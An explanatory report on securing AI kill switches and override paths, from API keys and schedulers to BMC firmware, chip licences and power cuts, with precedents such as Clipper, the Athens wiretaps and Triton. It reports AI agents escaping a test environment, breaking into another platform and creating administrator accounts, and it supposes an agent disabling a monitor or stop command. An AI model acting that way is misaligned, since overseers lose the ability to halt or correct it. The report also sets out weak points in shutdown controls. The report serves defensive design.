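# Securing kill switches and privileged override paths in AI systems against tampering

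## What are kill switches and override paths in AI computing?

A kill switch for an AI system is any mechanism designed to stop the system or the hardware it runs on. Industry has used such devices for decades. At a refinery, for example, a separate safety system halts the process when instruments detect a hazardous condition. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji), a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, starts with these industrial systems and then lists the many places in computing where a comparable switch could sit.

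A kill switch can act on any layer of software or equipment that an AI service depends on: the customer interface, the program that assigns jobs to machines, the servers, the chips inside them, or the data and power cables. Each layer has what Feldgoise and colleagues call an "intervention owner", the party with technical control of the switch, which may not be the model's developer. A kill switch also needs an override path, which is a control channel with more authority than the software the switch acts on. Examples include a server's management firmware and the key that signs a chip's operating licence.

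Suppose a company learns that one of its AI agents (a model that runs commands and uses tools without a person approving each step) is attacking outside systems, and someone orders it stopped.

### One stop order, layer by layer

The quickest place to act is the application programming interface, or API, through which customers' programs send requests to a model. There, the company that serves the model can revoke an access key, block an account or refuse all new requests. Anadolu reported that the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require the largest developers to keep such powers. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, can also suspend a customer's account. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 control mechanisms, rates that power as deployable today but notes that customers can move to another country's provider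 or buy their own machines. A stop at the API works only if the gateway that checks keys and the database of accounts are both intact. It also cannot stop a job that doesn't pass through the gateway, and the agent in this example may well be running inside the company's own cluster.

In a data centre, the tool for stopping a job is the cluster scheduler, the program that decides which machine runs which job. The company's infrastructure engineers control it and can end one job without affecting others, provided that the scheduler's own control software still responds. OpenAI's stopped responding on 11 December 2024. *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*, OpenAI's account of the outage, describes how a new monitoring service overwhelmed the control plane of Kubernetes, the software that manages its clusters. Engineers found the cause within minutes, but they needed the control plane to remove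 the service and could no longer access it. Full recovery came more than four hours after the first failures. Programs already placed on machines could largely run without the control plane until they lost the ability to look up one another's network addresses. A stop order sent through Kubernetes during the outage would presumably not have gone through either. OpenAI had no guaranteed emergency route into the control plane at the time and promised to build one.

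In November 2026 OpenAI announced a separate switch for its research jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system covers every research job that draws output from a model. Each job receives an identification number from a central service. Whenever the job needs output, it passes the number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model, and the engine checks with the central service whether the job may continue. If a monitoring system has marked the number as terminated, the engine rejects the request. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI placed the check there because research code is decentralised and changes often, while the inference layer has a few uniform code paths. Halting a job can take up to 35 seconds, because the system caches recent authorisations to handle the volume of requests. The switch works only if the engine performs the check, the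 central records are correct and the job presents its own number. It does not cover an engine that someone has set up outside the system.

A kill switch also depends on people deciding to use it and knowing everything it should stop. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, a security tool had already raised an alert about the same kind of evaluation on 27 June, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. After fresh alerts on 19 July, responders stopped the active evaluations. On 20 July they blocked the evaluation from running at all, denied research jobs outbound network access and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. By 23 July the company had reports that all jobs using that family of models were down. On 25 July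 it stopped all training and inference related to the model at issue. On 29 July, ten days after the fresh alerts, it shut down one more saved version that it had since found. A faster switch would not have helped with that version before it was found.

Those 22 accounts point to a weakness of the upper layers. If the software to be stopped has gained administrator rights over the scheduler, a stop order sent through the scheduler may not work. The operator then has to stop the software at a lower layer, on the servers themselves.

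Most servers carry a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on the main board that can power and monitor the machine and reinstall its software. The BMC runs firmware, which is software stored in a device's own chips that operates the device underneath any operating system. According to CISA (2023), the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, a BMC works separately from the operating system and allows remote control even when the server is shut down. Engineers call this out-of-band management because the control channel is independent of the machine's main processor and operating system. Administrators can use this channel to turn the power off and on remotely, according to iTnews' *CISA, NSA urge companies to harden up their BMC firmware*.

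The data centre's operator controls the BMCs, and for a developer that rents its machines, the operator is the cloud company. Powering off a server through its BMC is coarser than stopping a job at the scheduler because it ends every job on the server. Those jobs may also resume elsewhere, since schedulers commonly restart lost jobs on other machines. The great advantage of this method is that it works even if an attacker fully controls the server's operating system. However, it depends on the security of the BMC's firmware, its passwords and the network used to reach it. NSA (2023), the US signals intelligence agency, quotes an official who calls the firmware "highly privileged", and researchers have found serious flaws in it. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* warns that a compromised BMC can give an attacker access to an entire fleet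 of machines.

The next layer below the server board is the accelerators, the specialised chips that do the model's arithmetic. Control at this layer depends on cryptography, especially digital signatures. A signer uses a secret private key to compute a signature for a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is genuine but cannot produce one. Secure boot checks signatures at start-up so that the chip runs only firmware with a valid one. The component that makes the first check is called the root of trust, because no earlier component checks it and every later security check assumes that it works correctly. According to Ansari, the root of trust on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, relies on keys fused into the chip at manufacture. The H100 also supports attestation, in which a device produces a signed report of the firmware and configuration it is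 running, so that a distant party can check the chip without visiting it. The report is reliable only while the signing key stays secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) makes this point about chips that would attest to their location, since anyone who extracted the private key could fake the report.

A maker could use the same machinery to disable chips. One proposal is an operating licence, a signed and limited permission without which the chip stops or slows down. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) divides such a scheme into the licence, a meter that counts use, and throttling that begins when the permission runs out. Whoever held the signing key, which could be the chip maker or a regulator, could stop a chip even after a thief had taken it to another country, where no scheduler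 could reach it. The scheme would work even if the server's software had been tampered with, as long as the root of trust was sound and the signing key uncompromised. Off-switches of this kind do not yet exist for AI chips at the level of security their advocates want, and Ansari places them among the mechanisms that still require research and development.

The last group of kill switches cuts network or power connections. Network operators can block a single address or sever many connections at once, which isolates an agent but doesn't stop it computing or affect copies elsewhere. The data centre's operator can cut the electricity at the building, and the utility can cut it outside. Cutting power is the bluntest method because it shuts down every customer on the site. It also depends least on the AI cluster's software, although computers usually run the building's power equipment too. Even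 so, it may not work, or may not be available in time. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost the grid, and concludes that US officials could not lawfully order a power cut at short notice.

### Orders and permissions

Most of the switches described so far are active stops, which act when a message arrives. A dead-man's switch instead stops the system unless permission to continue keeps arriving, like the handle in a train cab that applies the brakes when the driver lets go.

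If an attacker cuts the network cable between a control centre and a cluster that uses an active stop, the shutdown order never arrives and the cluster keeps running. With a dead-man's switch, the cluster stops receiving permission to run and halts after a while, even if its work is legitimate and everybody wants it to continue.

Proposals for chips favour the dead-man's switch, which halts a chip unless its authorisation is renewed. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, argues that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips that are in unknown places, shielded and disconnected from the internet. A dead-man's switch needs no such signal. In his design, the chip contains many small security circuits, each of which generates a nonce, a random number used only once. The chip's owner sends the nonce to an authoriser, who signs a licence valid only for that nonce, so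 the owner cannot reuse an old licence. The circuit checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance, which falls by one with each authorised operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the circuit halts the part of the chip it controls. The authoriser would keep the signing key in a hardware security module (HSM), a hardened device that signs with the keys it stores without releasing them.

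A chip disconnected by a cut cable can use up its remaining allowance. But the allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so once the chip loses power, it cannot resume without a fresh licence.

In OpenAI's Control Room, a termination is an active order to the central service, but the engine also needs permission before it produces output. Raj reports that the system denies all requests if the central service becomes unavailable, a behaviour security engineers call "fail-closed".

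### The two errors

Every design in this field can fail to act when it should (a failure to stop) or act when it should not (a wrongful stop). A wrongful stop can happen by accident or because an attacker triggers it. Petrie's security goals require that the circuits prevent unauthorised use of large numbers of chips and that nobody can exploit them to block legitimate use. An attack on the signing key can cause either failure. A thief who copies the key can issue unlimited licences, so the off-switch never acts again, while a saboteur who destroys every copy disables the chips permanently.

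Reducing the risk that a system fails to stop tends to increase the risk that it stops when it should keep running. With a dead-man's switch, if each permission lasts for a time *T*, the system can run for up to *T* after the authoriser decides to withhold further permissions. A shorter *T* reduces this delay, but more breaks in communication will then outlast the current permission and halt a system that should have kept running. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, to give operators time to restore the connection or to deliver licences by satellite or on a physical storage device. A dangerous model could then also keep running for days. His licences limit the number of operations rather than the time, but the trade-off is the same.

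Adding more switches involves a similar trade-off. Suppose a system has three independent active switches, and over some period each has a 1% chance of not acting when it should and a 1% chance of acting when it should not. If any one switch can stop the system, the stop fails only if all three fail, which has a one-in-a-million chance, but the chance of a wrongful stop rises to about 3%. If all three must agree, these two probabilities are swapped. Requiring two out of three lowers both to about 0.03%, so spending money on more switches can reduce the trade-off. However, these figures assume that the switches fail independently. One flaw in firmware that all three share would disable them together, which engineers call a common-cause failure, and an attacker will look for such a flaw.

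How much of each error to accept depends on how much harm a wrongful stop would do. Feldgoise and colleagues advise choosing the least disruptive intervention that will halt the incident, since broader stops cause more collateral damage. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* notes that critical services may rely on the model someone wants to shut down. The balance is easier to strike for a research cluster. OpenAI has accepted losing experiments and time there when Control Room fails, while its public services keep separate tools for taking a model down.

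## Why do override paths attract attackers?

Someone who wants to control 10,000 servers can break into them one by one, or can break into the management channel that controls them all. Suppose breaching each server takes an attacker one day and breaching the channel takes 500 days. The channel is then the faster target for anyone who wants more than 500 servers. An override path therefore needs stronger defences the more machines it controls, and being better defended than any one of those machines isn't enough to make it secure.

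An override path is more valuable to attackers because it has authority over the security software on the machines. An attacker who takes control of the path does not have to defeat that software.

Override paths are powerful, yet they often receive less scrutiny than ordinary software because people seldom use them. *CALEA Was a National Security Disaster Waiting to Happen* (Landau, 2024) describes this problem in the wiretap functions that US law requires in telephone networks. It quotes an objection that Landau, Steven Bellovin and Matt Blaze raised after the government extended the requirement to internet telephony. They argued that a phone company has little reason to pay for careful development of wiretap software because its own business does not rely on it. Few friendly users see the software and report its flaws, while the criminals and spies it targets have a strong incentive to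 find flaws and keep them secret.

Landau recounts that a former technical director at the NSA told her in 2011 that the agency had found security problems in every wiretap-ready switch it tested. That same year, she asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which enforced the requirement, whether its oversight included threat modelling, the systematic study of how someone might attack a system. The staff replied that they had never thought about it. Both accounts are Landau's recollections of conversations, and she is a long-standing critic of the law.

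Kill switches are easy to neglect. Customers report a broken login page within minutes, but an emergency stop can be broken for years before a test or an emergency reveals the fault.

A captured path can also be hard to recover. An administrator who suspects a break-in will often wipe the server and reinstall its operating system. That leaves the BMC's firmware untouched, because it is stored on separate chips, so an intruder there can keep their access. A stolen signing key also survives reinstallation and remains dangerous until every device stops accepting it. This advantage depends on where the path is, since an attacker who has altered ordinary system software may lose access at the next upgrade.

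### Blocking a stop, forcing one, or using the path for something else

An attacker may want to block a shutdown so that a system keeps running after its operator orders it off. Another may want to force a shutdown to cause damage, or threaten one to extort a ransom. A spy may want the override path's other powers, such as reading data or installing software.

How hard each attack is depends on the design of the switch. Cutting the connection blocks an active stop but sets off a dead-man's switch. An attacker needs a forged or stolen authorisation to trigger an active stop or to keep a dead-man's switch from going off. An attacker can use the override path to spy or gain wider control only if the path can do more than stop the machine, or leads to something that can.

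These differences matter when reading the record, because the best-known cases do not all show the same kind of attack.

### An off switch in every electricity meter

The clearest early statement that a mass off-switch is a strategic target comes from *Who controls the off switch?* (Anderson and Fuloria, 2010), which examined smart meters. Energy companies were starting to install these meters by the hundred million and could use them to disconnect homes remotely. Britain alone planned to replace 47 million meters, according to the paper's announcement. The companies mainly wanted the switch for collecting debts, because it let them move a customer who had not paid to a prepayment tariff without court orders or home visits.

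Before smart meters, an enemy trying to black out a country had to attack power stations or transmission lines, which the industry was learning to defend. Anderson and Fuloria argued that the meters offered a way round those defences. In the worst case they describe, an attacker takes over the central control system, orders every meter to cut the supply, and then changes the meters' cryptographic keys so that the energy company can't reverse the order. Electricians have to bypass the meters by hand. Some homes go without power for weeks, people die of cold or because medical equipment fails, and replacing the meters takes years.

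This scenario was worked out from the design, and the paper reports no such attack. The change of keys is its most useful detail, because a company that still controls its meters can restore power quickly, while one that has lost control of them faces a disaster. Similarly, if AI chips needed a licence to run, the damage from a wrongful stop would depend heavily on whether the operator could still issue valid licences afterwards.

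Recovery is difficult to design. If one company loses its key, another could use its own key to take over the stranded meters. But a thief who stole the second company's key could use the same mechanism to spread the attack. Anderson and Fuloria suggested that a takeover should require several companies, or a company and the regulator, and that the equipment should allow only a few thousand takeovers a day. Such a limit suits a billing system but is harder to combine with a kill switch that may have to halt a whole cluster at once.

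The designers of prepayment electricity meters could not give each household an emergency "on" button, because it would have opened another route to theft. Criminals had already stolen a machine that issued meter credit and used it to sell electricity at a discount. Similarly, letting an AI chip's owner override a missing licence would defeat the purpose of the licence.

Anderson and Fuloria preferred, where they could, to remove the need for a remote disconnection command that an attacker could abuse. To reduce demand during a shortage, a company could raise a household's price tenfold for two hours, as agreed with the customer in advance, and let the household switch to its own batteries. The company would then have far less need to disconnect households remotely.

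### Three systems built for the authorities

Most real cases of attackers capturing override paths involve systems that gave police and intelligence agencies access to private communications. Attackers have also targeted industrial shutdown systems, but the access systems show more clearly what happens when a government requires a privileged channel in other people's equipment.

#### The Clipper chip

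The Clipper chip was an encryption device that the US government promoted in the early 1990s. The NSA designed it with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), according to a press report that Koontz (1994) copied to a mailing list. The chip gave users strong encryption but included a way for investigators to decrypt their conversations. Before two chips communicated, they exchanged a "Law Enforcement Access Field". *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze's later retrospective, explains that this field held a copy of the key for that conversation, encrypted with another key that the government kept. Two agencies each held part of the government's key, and investigators needed a warrant to get the parts.

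These safeguards protected the public against misuse by officials, but *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) showed that users could keep the strong encryption while making the access field useless to the government. Blaze, then at AT&T Bell Laboratories, did not have to steal the escrowed keys or break the cipher, because the devices' check on the field was too weak to guarantee that it was genuine.

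NIST (1994) answered that the technology still met its basic objective of providing secure communication while allowing lawful wiretaps. That was true for users who left their devices alone. But people who expected a wiretap had the most reason to tamper, and they would have had physical access to the device.

This case came from a researcher's demonstration, not from the discovery of a long-running abuse. In *Paper available via ftp* (1994), a message announcing his draft, Blaze wrote that he had examined a prototype card and understood that the production version would differ in some respects. Of the three cases, his result is the closest to blocking a stop, because the owner keeps the useful part of a device and disables the part meant for someone else's use. Nvidia has since cited Clipper in arguing against kill switches in chips.

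#### The Greek wiretaps

In Greece, the intruders wanted to use the override path themselves. The mobile operator Vodafone Greece ran its network on Ericsson switches, and in early 2003 it installed a software upgrade that included a function for lawful wiretaps. *The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007) uses parliamentary depositions, technical documents and interviews to reconstruct what followed.

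Ericsson also sold a management program in which staff would enter each court-approved wiretap. An auditor could find taps without a warrant by comparing the program's list with the taps active on the switches. Vodafone's switches could tap phones, but the company had not bought this program, so it lacked both the normal controls on tapping and the records that would have exposed misuse.

Between 4 and 10 August 2004, just before the Athens Olympics, unknown people installed software on three switches. They added a fourth switch in October. The software used the wiretap function to copy calls to prepaid mobile phones, and it hid its own activity. The attackers targeted about 100 people, including the prime minister, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, and an employee of the US embassy.

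The operation came to light because the intruders made a mistake. On 24 January 2005 they updated their software, which interfered with the delivery of text messages and set off an automatic failure report. Ericsson investigated and told Vodafone on 4 March that its switches contained unauthorised software. The taps had by then been in place for about seven months. (Landau gives ten months, but the dated timeline in *The Athens Affair* does not support that.)

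Vodafone's chief executive had the software removed four days later, which probably warned the intruders and gave them time to disappear. The company also lost evidence when it overwrote access logs during an upgrade and destroyed visitors' books under its normal retention rules. A Greek authority fined it €76 million. In 2007, Prevelakis and Spinellis could not say who was responsible or whether anyone inside the company had helped. The podcast Darknet Diaries lists a later headline about a Greek arrest warrant for an alleged CIA agent, but a warrant does not prove who was responsible.

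The intruders' foothold was less durable than one in separate firmware would have been. In February 2005, before anyone at Vodafone knew of the taps, a routine software upgrade of one switch destroyed the hidden code there. The operation went undetected for so long because monitoring was lacking. Prevelakis and Spinellis argue that the companies already had the data to find it, since an analysis of call records might have revealed the link between the targets' calls and the prepaid phones.

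#### Salt Typhoon

The American case is larger and less well documented. The 1994 Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) requires phone companies to build wiretapping into their networks. In October 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that hackers tied to the Chinese government had entered the networks of several US broadband providers and might have reached the systems that handle court-ordered wiretaps. The group, which Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon, breached at least nine large US providers, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen, as Gallagher (2026) recounts in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*.

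The FBI and CISA confirmed in a joint statement that the intruders had copied some information subject to court-ordered law enforcement requests. Nextgov/FCW's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025) also reported that the group had breached the wiretap systems of several companies. Landau explains that such records are worth stealing even without the calls, because China could learn from a list of wiretap orders which of its agents the United States had identified and which it had not. An authority that licensed AI chips might hold a similarly valuable list of who runs which chips and how many.

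The public evidence is good that the hackers were after wiretap information, but much weaker that they got in through the wiretap interface. Landau thinks the breach "almost certainly" resulted from CALEA. The Congressional Research Service's *Salt Typhoon Hacks of Telecommunications Companies and Federal Response Implications* (2025) was more cautious, noting that officials had disclosed neither the hackers' methods nor the specific systems they targeted.

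Nobody has published a start date for the intrusion. Landau quotes the Journal's sources as saying the hackers had access for "months or longer". According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, US agencies had been investigating since late spring 2024, but after that November's election they said the hackers probably still had access. In August 2025, CISA (2025) and its partners were still warning that Chinese state-sponsored hackers, whose activity overlapped with Salt Typhoon's, were keeping long-term access to networks worldwide.

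Attackers may also have targeted the government's own wiretap systems. *FBI investigating ‘suspicious’ cyber activities on critical surveillance network* (Reid, Lyngaas and colleagues, 2026) reported a suspected incident on the network the FBI uses to manage wiretaps and surveillance warrants. It was unclear whether the incident was connected to Salt Typhoon.

In January 2025 the FCC ruled that CALEA obliged phone companies to take security measures, but it reversed the ruling in November as "unlawful and ineffective", according to Decipher's *Government, Private Sector Officials Mull Telecom Security Woes* (2025). Between the two decisions, Matt Blaze (2025) told a House subcommittee that a wiretap interface in every switch was an open invitation to foreign adversaries. He asked Congress to require continuing security tests and to have the function turned off wherever no wiretap was active.

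### How far the comparison holds for a stop-only channel

All three systems existed to let someone read other people's communications, which a kill switch does not have to do. In its narrowest form, its channel would carry only signed orders to stop, and the device receiving them would neither return data nor accept new software. An attacker who captured that channel could not use it to copy a model or eavesdrop on its users. The Greek and American cases are therefore weak evidence against a channel that can only stop a machine.

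Few existing override paths are limited to stopping a system. A BMC can reinstall a server, and someone who holds the key that signs a chip's firmware can replace the code that enforces every other rule. Anderson and Fuloria describe the same problem with meters. The industry was installing them before it had settled the specification, so it needed a way to change their software remotely. An attacker who took over the upgrade channel would control the off switch too. A designer who wants a stop-only channel has to separate it from the upgrade channel and also protect the upgrade channel, because an attacker could use an upgrade to remove the limit.

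Restricting a channel to stop orders also doesn't prevent wrongful stops, which were the meter paper's whole concern. Nor does it keep owners from disabling the switch in their own equipment, as Blaze showed Clipper's users could.

A forced stop is also usually easier to detect than a blocked one. People would notice at once if an attacker stopped a busy AI service, and the harm would come from the interruption and the time needed to recover. The Greek taps lasted for months because the phones kept working. A blocked stop can be just as hard to notice, since the system behaves normally until somebody tries to halt it. Operators can check for this by testing the switch regularly, though the tests require some planned interruptions.

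Blaze's remedy for wiretaps is for the phone company to leave the function off until a warrant arrives. This does not work well for kill switches, because an emergency stop that someone must first enable may come too late. A kill switch therefore generally has to stay ready, and exposed to attack, all the time.

### Who would attack an AI kill switch?

Anderson and Fuloria listed states, terrorists, environmental activists, extortionists and disgruntled former employees as possible attackers of the meters. The list for AI computing is somewhat different, mainly because the owner of a chip and the software running on it may both resist a stop. The table gives each attacker's most likely aim, judged from motive and past cases.

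| Attacker | Starting position | Most likely aim | Closest precedent or scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals | No authorised access, but stolen passwords or known flaws may provide it | Force a stop, or threaten to, for ransom | The extortionist described by Anderson and Fuloria |
| Insiders | Valid passwords, access to keys or buildings, knowledge of procedures | Any of the three, depending on motive | Suspected but unproven help in the Greek wiretaps |
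| Chip owners | Physical possession of the device and as much time as they like | Block a stop or escape a licence | Blaze's defeat of Clipper's access field |
| States | Money, specialists and patience; may recruit insiders or compromise suppliers | Spy, or prepare a forced stop for use in a crisis | Salt Typhoon for spying; Volt Typhoon for disruption |
| The AI system being stopped | Already runs on the machines, sometimes with tools and passwords | Block a stop or gain wider control | Administrator accounts created by OpenAI's models in 2026 |

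According to the Congressional Research Service, the US intelligence community assesses that break-ins by Volt Typhoon, another Chinese group, have limited value for spying and serve to prepare for disrupting American infrastructure. A state with that aim would have good reason to gain control of a kill switch for AI computing and leave it unused until a conflict, and the operator would see nothing wrong in the meantime.

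No single defence stops every attacker in the table. Requiring several people to approve each use of a signing key makes it harder for one corrupt employee to misuse the key, but it does not hinder an owner who attacks the chip in a laboratory. Tamper-resistant chips help against that owner but do little against a criminal who has stolen an administrator's password. Attackers can also work together, as when a state pays an insider or a company evades its chip licence with its government's help.

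The AI system itself is an unusual potential attacker. Unlike a meter, which could not prevent its own disconnection, an AI agent that can run commands may be able to interfere with the controls over it. In 2026 developers disclosed several cases in which AI agents took unauthorised actions, including break-ins at other organisations. Even without any wish to survive, an agent might disable a monitor or a stop command that obstructed some other goal.

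An AI agent that tries to tamper with its own override path already has computing power and a place inside the network, and its operator may have given it passwords. An outside intruder would have to obtain all of these. But the agent can directly use only the channels its software can reach, so it would need a person's help to open a server or rewire a power supply. The most direct protection is to put the override path on a network that the AI system's machines cannot reach, and to keep its passwords and keys off those machines.

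## What has happened when shutdown systems in other industries were attacked or misused?

Putting an override path on its own network helps only if that network is actually isolated. In 2017, hackers reached the emergency shutdown equipment at a Saudi refinery, although it was supposed to be isolated. They apparently wanted to prevent it from shutting down the plant in an emergency. The other cases below, from railways, car sales and satellite internet, mostly involve systems that were stopped when they should have kept running.

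### Triton and the refinery's safety controllers

A refinery's safety instrumented system is its separate shutdown system, made up of sensors and controllers. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) describes it as protection against failures that could damage equipment or kill people. For instance, if the pressure in a vessel passes a set limit, a controller might cut the fuel to the burners regardless of what the operators are doing. Petro Rabigh's refinery used Schneider Electric's Triconex safety controllers.

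Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022) reconstructs the attack from public reports. By May 2017 the intruders had entered the company's office network through a poorly configured firewall. They stole administrators' passwords and crossed into the plant's network. On 29 May they installed a backdoor on the workstation engineers used to program the safety controllers. Julian Gutmanis, who investigated on site, blamed a badly configured boundary between the office and plant networks, according to CyberScoop's *Trisis investigator says Saudi plant outage could have been prevented* (2019). Schneider Electric's Andrew Kling said in Control Global's *First cyber attack on unguarded SIS reported* (2018) that the refinery had connected its safety system to a buffer zone on the company's wider network, which gave the intruders a route in.

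The one remaining barrier was a mechanical key switch on the front panel of each controller. The controller accepts changes to its program when the switch is in the "program" position, but not when it is in the "run" position. The malware, which researchers named Triton, could deliver its payload only in the program position, according to ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)*, an advisory from the US government's industrial cybersecurity team. Hackers could not have turned the key remotely, but the refinery had left it in that position. On the podcast Darknet Diaries, the narrator guesses that the reason was laziness, since changing a program properly meant a ten-minute walk from the control room to the controller, but this is not an official finding.

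The key mattered because the controllers did not authenticate the workstation that sent them new programs. Alarms on the operators' screens showed that the controllers were in program mode, but Idaho National Laboratory found that staff dismissed them, because the plant's procedures only required someone to acknowledge such alarms once a day.

Accounts differ on whether Schneider Electric's product was at fault. Control Global reported in January 2018 that Triton used no inherent vulnerability in the company's devices, while Idaho National Laboratory describes a flaw in some firmware versions that let the malware gain higher privileges. Either way, keeping the controller's key in the run position would probably have stopped the attack.

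The malware gave itself away twice. On 2 June, minutes after the intruders installed an early version, one controller detected a fault and shut the refinery down. Schneider Electric's engineers put this down to a mechanical failure, and the refinery restarted after seven days. Gutmanis said the investigation had covered mechanics and engineering but not cybersecurity. The intruders kept their access for another two months. On the evening of 4 August, six controllers tripped the plant again. Each controller has redundant processors, and a check that compares the code on them had failed, so the controllers treated this as an internal fault and moved the refinery to a safe state. It stayed shut for ten days and lost an estimated $938,000 in revenue. (Gutmanis put both outages at about a week.)

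The attackers almost certainly did not want these shutdowns. The US Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* describes the indictment of an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute. The indictment alleges that he and others designed Triton to disable the safety system while everything appeared normal. No court has tested that claim, but Kling also thought the shutdown was unintended and that without it the malware would probably have gone unnoticed. The refinery would then have run without its protection until it was needed, either in an accident or in a second attack on the ordinary controls.

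The attackers planned to prevent the controllers from stopping the plant. But the controllers respond to their own faults by stopping it, so the attack caused a wrongful shutdown and the refinery lost ten days' production. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* attributes the shutdown to bugs in the malware, which more careful attackers might have fixed. The attackers had time to improve, and Miller, Brubaker and colleagues (2019), in *TRITON Actor TTP Profile, Custom Attack Tools, Detections, and ATT&CK Mapping*, reported finding them inside a second critical facility.

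The recommended fixes were simple. Schneider Electric told customers to turn the key to the "run" position, remove it and lock it away. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2017) advised them to show an alarm whenever a controller is in program mode, and never to connect a laptop from another network to the safety network without first clearing it of malware. The refinery already had the alarm, so an alarm helps only where someone is required to act on it.

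### Trains that strangers could stop

On 25 August 2023, somebody broadcast an emergency stop signal to trains near Szczecin in north-west Poland. More than 20 trains halted at about 23:30, and traffic resumed at around 02:00, according to the transport news portal CFTS. Further signals stopped trains on the line between Warsaw and Białystok on 27 August.

The radio-stop signal is meant for emergencies on the track. Polish State Railways said in a statement quoted by Gizmodo that the signal immediately stops every train whose radio operates on the frequency in use. In *Remotely Stopping Polish Trains*, Schneier quotes Wired's report that the radio system neither encrypts nor authenticates the command, so anyone with cheap off-the-shelf equipment can send it.

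Recovery took only hours because the signal halts a train without damaging it or changing its software. On one line, according to Gizmodo, staff checked that there was no danger, and the traffic controller then let the driver continue. But restarting the trains did not fix the missing authentication. The article *Crisis Management System on Rail Networks in Poland* refers to radio-stop signals from 2020 to 2023. In an undated notice, Poland's internal security agency, ABW, describes how several services caught a man trying to immobilise another train.

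In March 2022, a failure of the electronic traffic control systems disrupted Polish railways more than sabotage did in this period. It took 457 trains out of service and delayed 1,328 more, often by over two hours.

American trains have a similar weakness, which nobody is known to have exploited. A device on the last car exchanges data by radio with a unit in the locomotive and can apply the brakes on command. CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)* (2025) warns that every version of this link relies on a checksum, a short number computed from the message. A checksum reveals whether interference has garbled a message, but it does not show who sent it, because anybody who knows the public method can compute a correct one. The flaw, catalogued as CVE-2025-1727, could let an attacker stop a train suddenly or cause its brakes to fail.

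CISA first published the warning on 10 July 2025. SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio* claims in its headline that the industry had known about the flaw for 20 years. CISA credits two researchers, Neil Smith and Eric Reuter, but doesn't date their first report, so the exact delay is uncertain. The repair will be slow because the flaw is in a standard that several manufacturers share. Siemens has confirmed that it affects two of its products, and CISA also lists devices from Wabtec and DPS Electronics. The Association of American Railroads is working on new equipment and a new protocol. Until they are available, CISA recommends general precautions such as firewalls and virtual private networks (VPNs), which give remote staff encrypted connections. These do little against a forged radio message. CISA notes that the flaw can't be exploited remotely, so an attacker has to be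 nearby.

### Cars and modems disabled through their own management systems

The Polish and American rail links have no effective check on the sender. A car dealership in Austin, Texas, protected its off-switch with a password but still lost control of the switch in 2010.

Texas Auto Center, a car dealership, sold cars on credit and fitted them with devices that could sound the horn or prevent the engine from starting if the buyer fell behind on payments. Staff controlled the devices through a website. Police accused a 20-year-old former employee of using the website to disable more than 100 cars and charged him with a felony (Carlton, 2010, *Texan accused of disabling 100 cars over Internet*). Owners were stranded at home or at work, lost wages and paid for tow trucks.

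The dealership had reportedly closed the man's account when he left. Infosecurity Magazine's *Disgruntled employee accused of remotely disabling over 100 cars* reports that he allegedly logged in with a colleague's password, which gave him access to the records of 1,100 customers. The manager at first dismissed the complaints as mechanical failure, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Disgruntled hacker remotely disables 100 cars*. Engineers at the Saudi refinery later made the same mistake. The trouble ended only when the dealership reset its passwords, according to The Register's *Ex-worker blamed for car immobilisation hack* (2010). Closing the man's account was not enough because a departing employee can remember other people's passwords, and one password was apparently enough to disable dozens of cars.

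The attack on KA-SAT, a satellite internet network, used the same kind of weakness on a much larger scale. KA-SAT's owner, Viasat, and Skylogic, the contractor that ran the ground equipment, looked after customers' modems through a management network. The attackers used that network as a kill switch, although it wasn't built to be one.

Attackers disabled modems on Viasat's KA-SAT satellite network as Russia invaded Ukraine. On the afternoon of 23 February 2022, someone began trying to log in to a VPN that administrators used to reach a management centre in Turin. After several failures they found a working credential, according to CyberScoop's *Satellite hack on eve of Ukraine war was a coordinated, multi-pronged assault*. About half a day after the first attempts, large numbers of modems across Europe were dropping off the network. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022)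 explains that the attackers moved through the trusted management network and then sent many modems at once legitimate management commands that overwrote data they needed to connect. Between 40,000 and 45,000 of the 110,000 to 120,000 modems that KA-SAT served went down.

A second attack hindered recovery by flooding Viasat's servers with more than 100,000 requests in five minutes, so modems that had lost their connection could not reconnect. The American and European governments attributed the operation to Russia that May.

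Viasat's account of the break-in has changed, though in both versions the attackers used the company's own tools against its customers. In 2022 Viasat blamed a misconfigured VPN and said it had no evidence that the attackers had used its normal software distribution process. A year later its security chief, Mark Colaluca, said the hackers had reached a server that delivered software updates and used it to send malware that wiped the modems' memory. According to The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents*, he also said that Viasat still did not know how the hackers had got into the VPN and had considered whether an insider helped.

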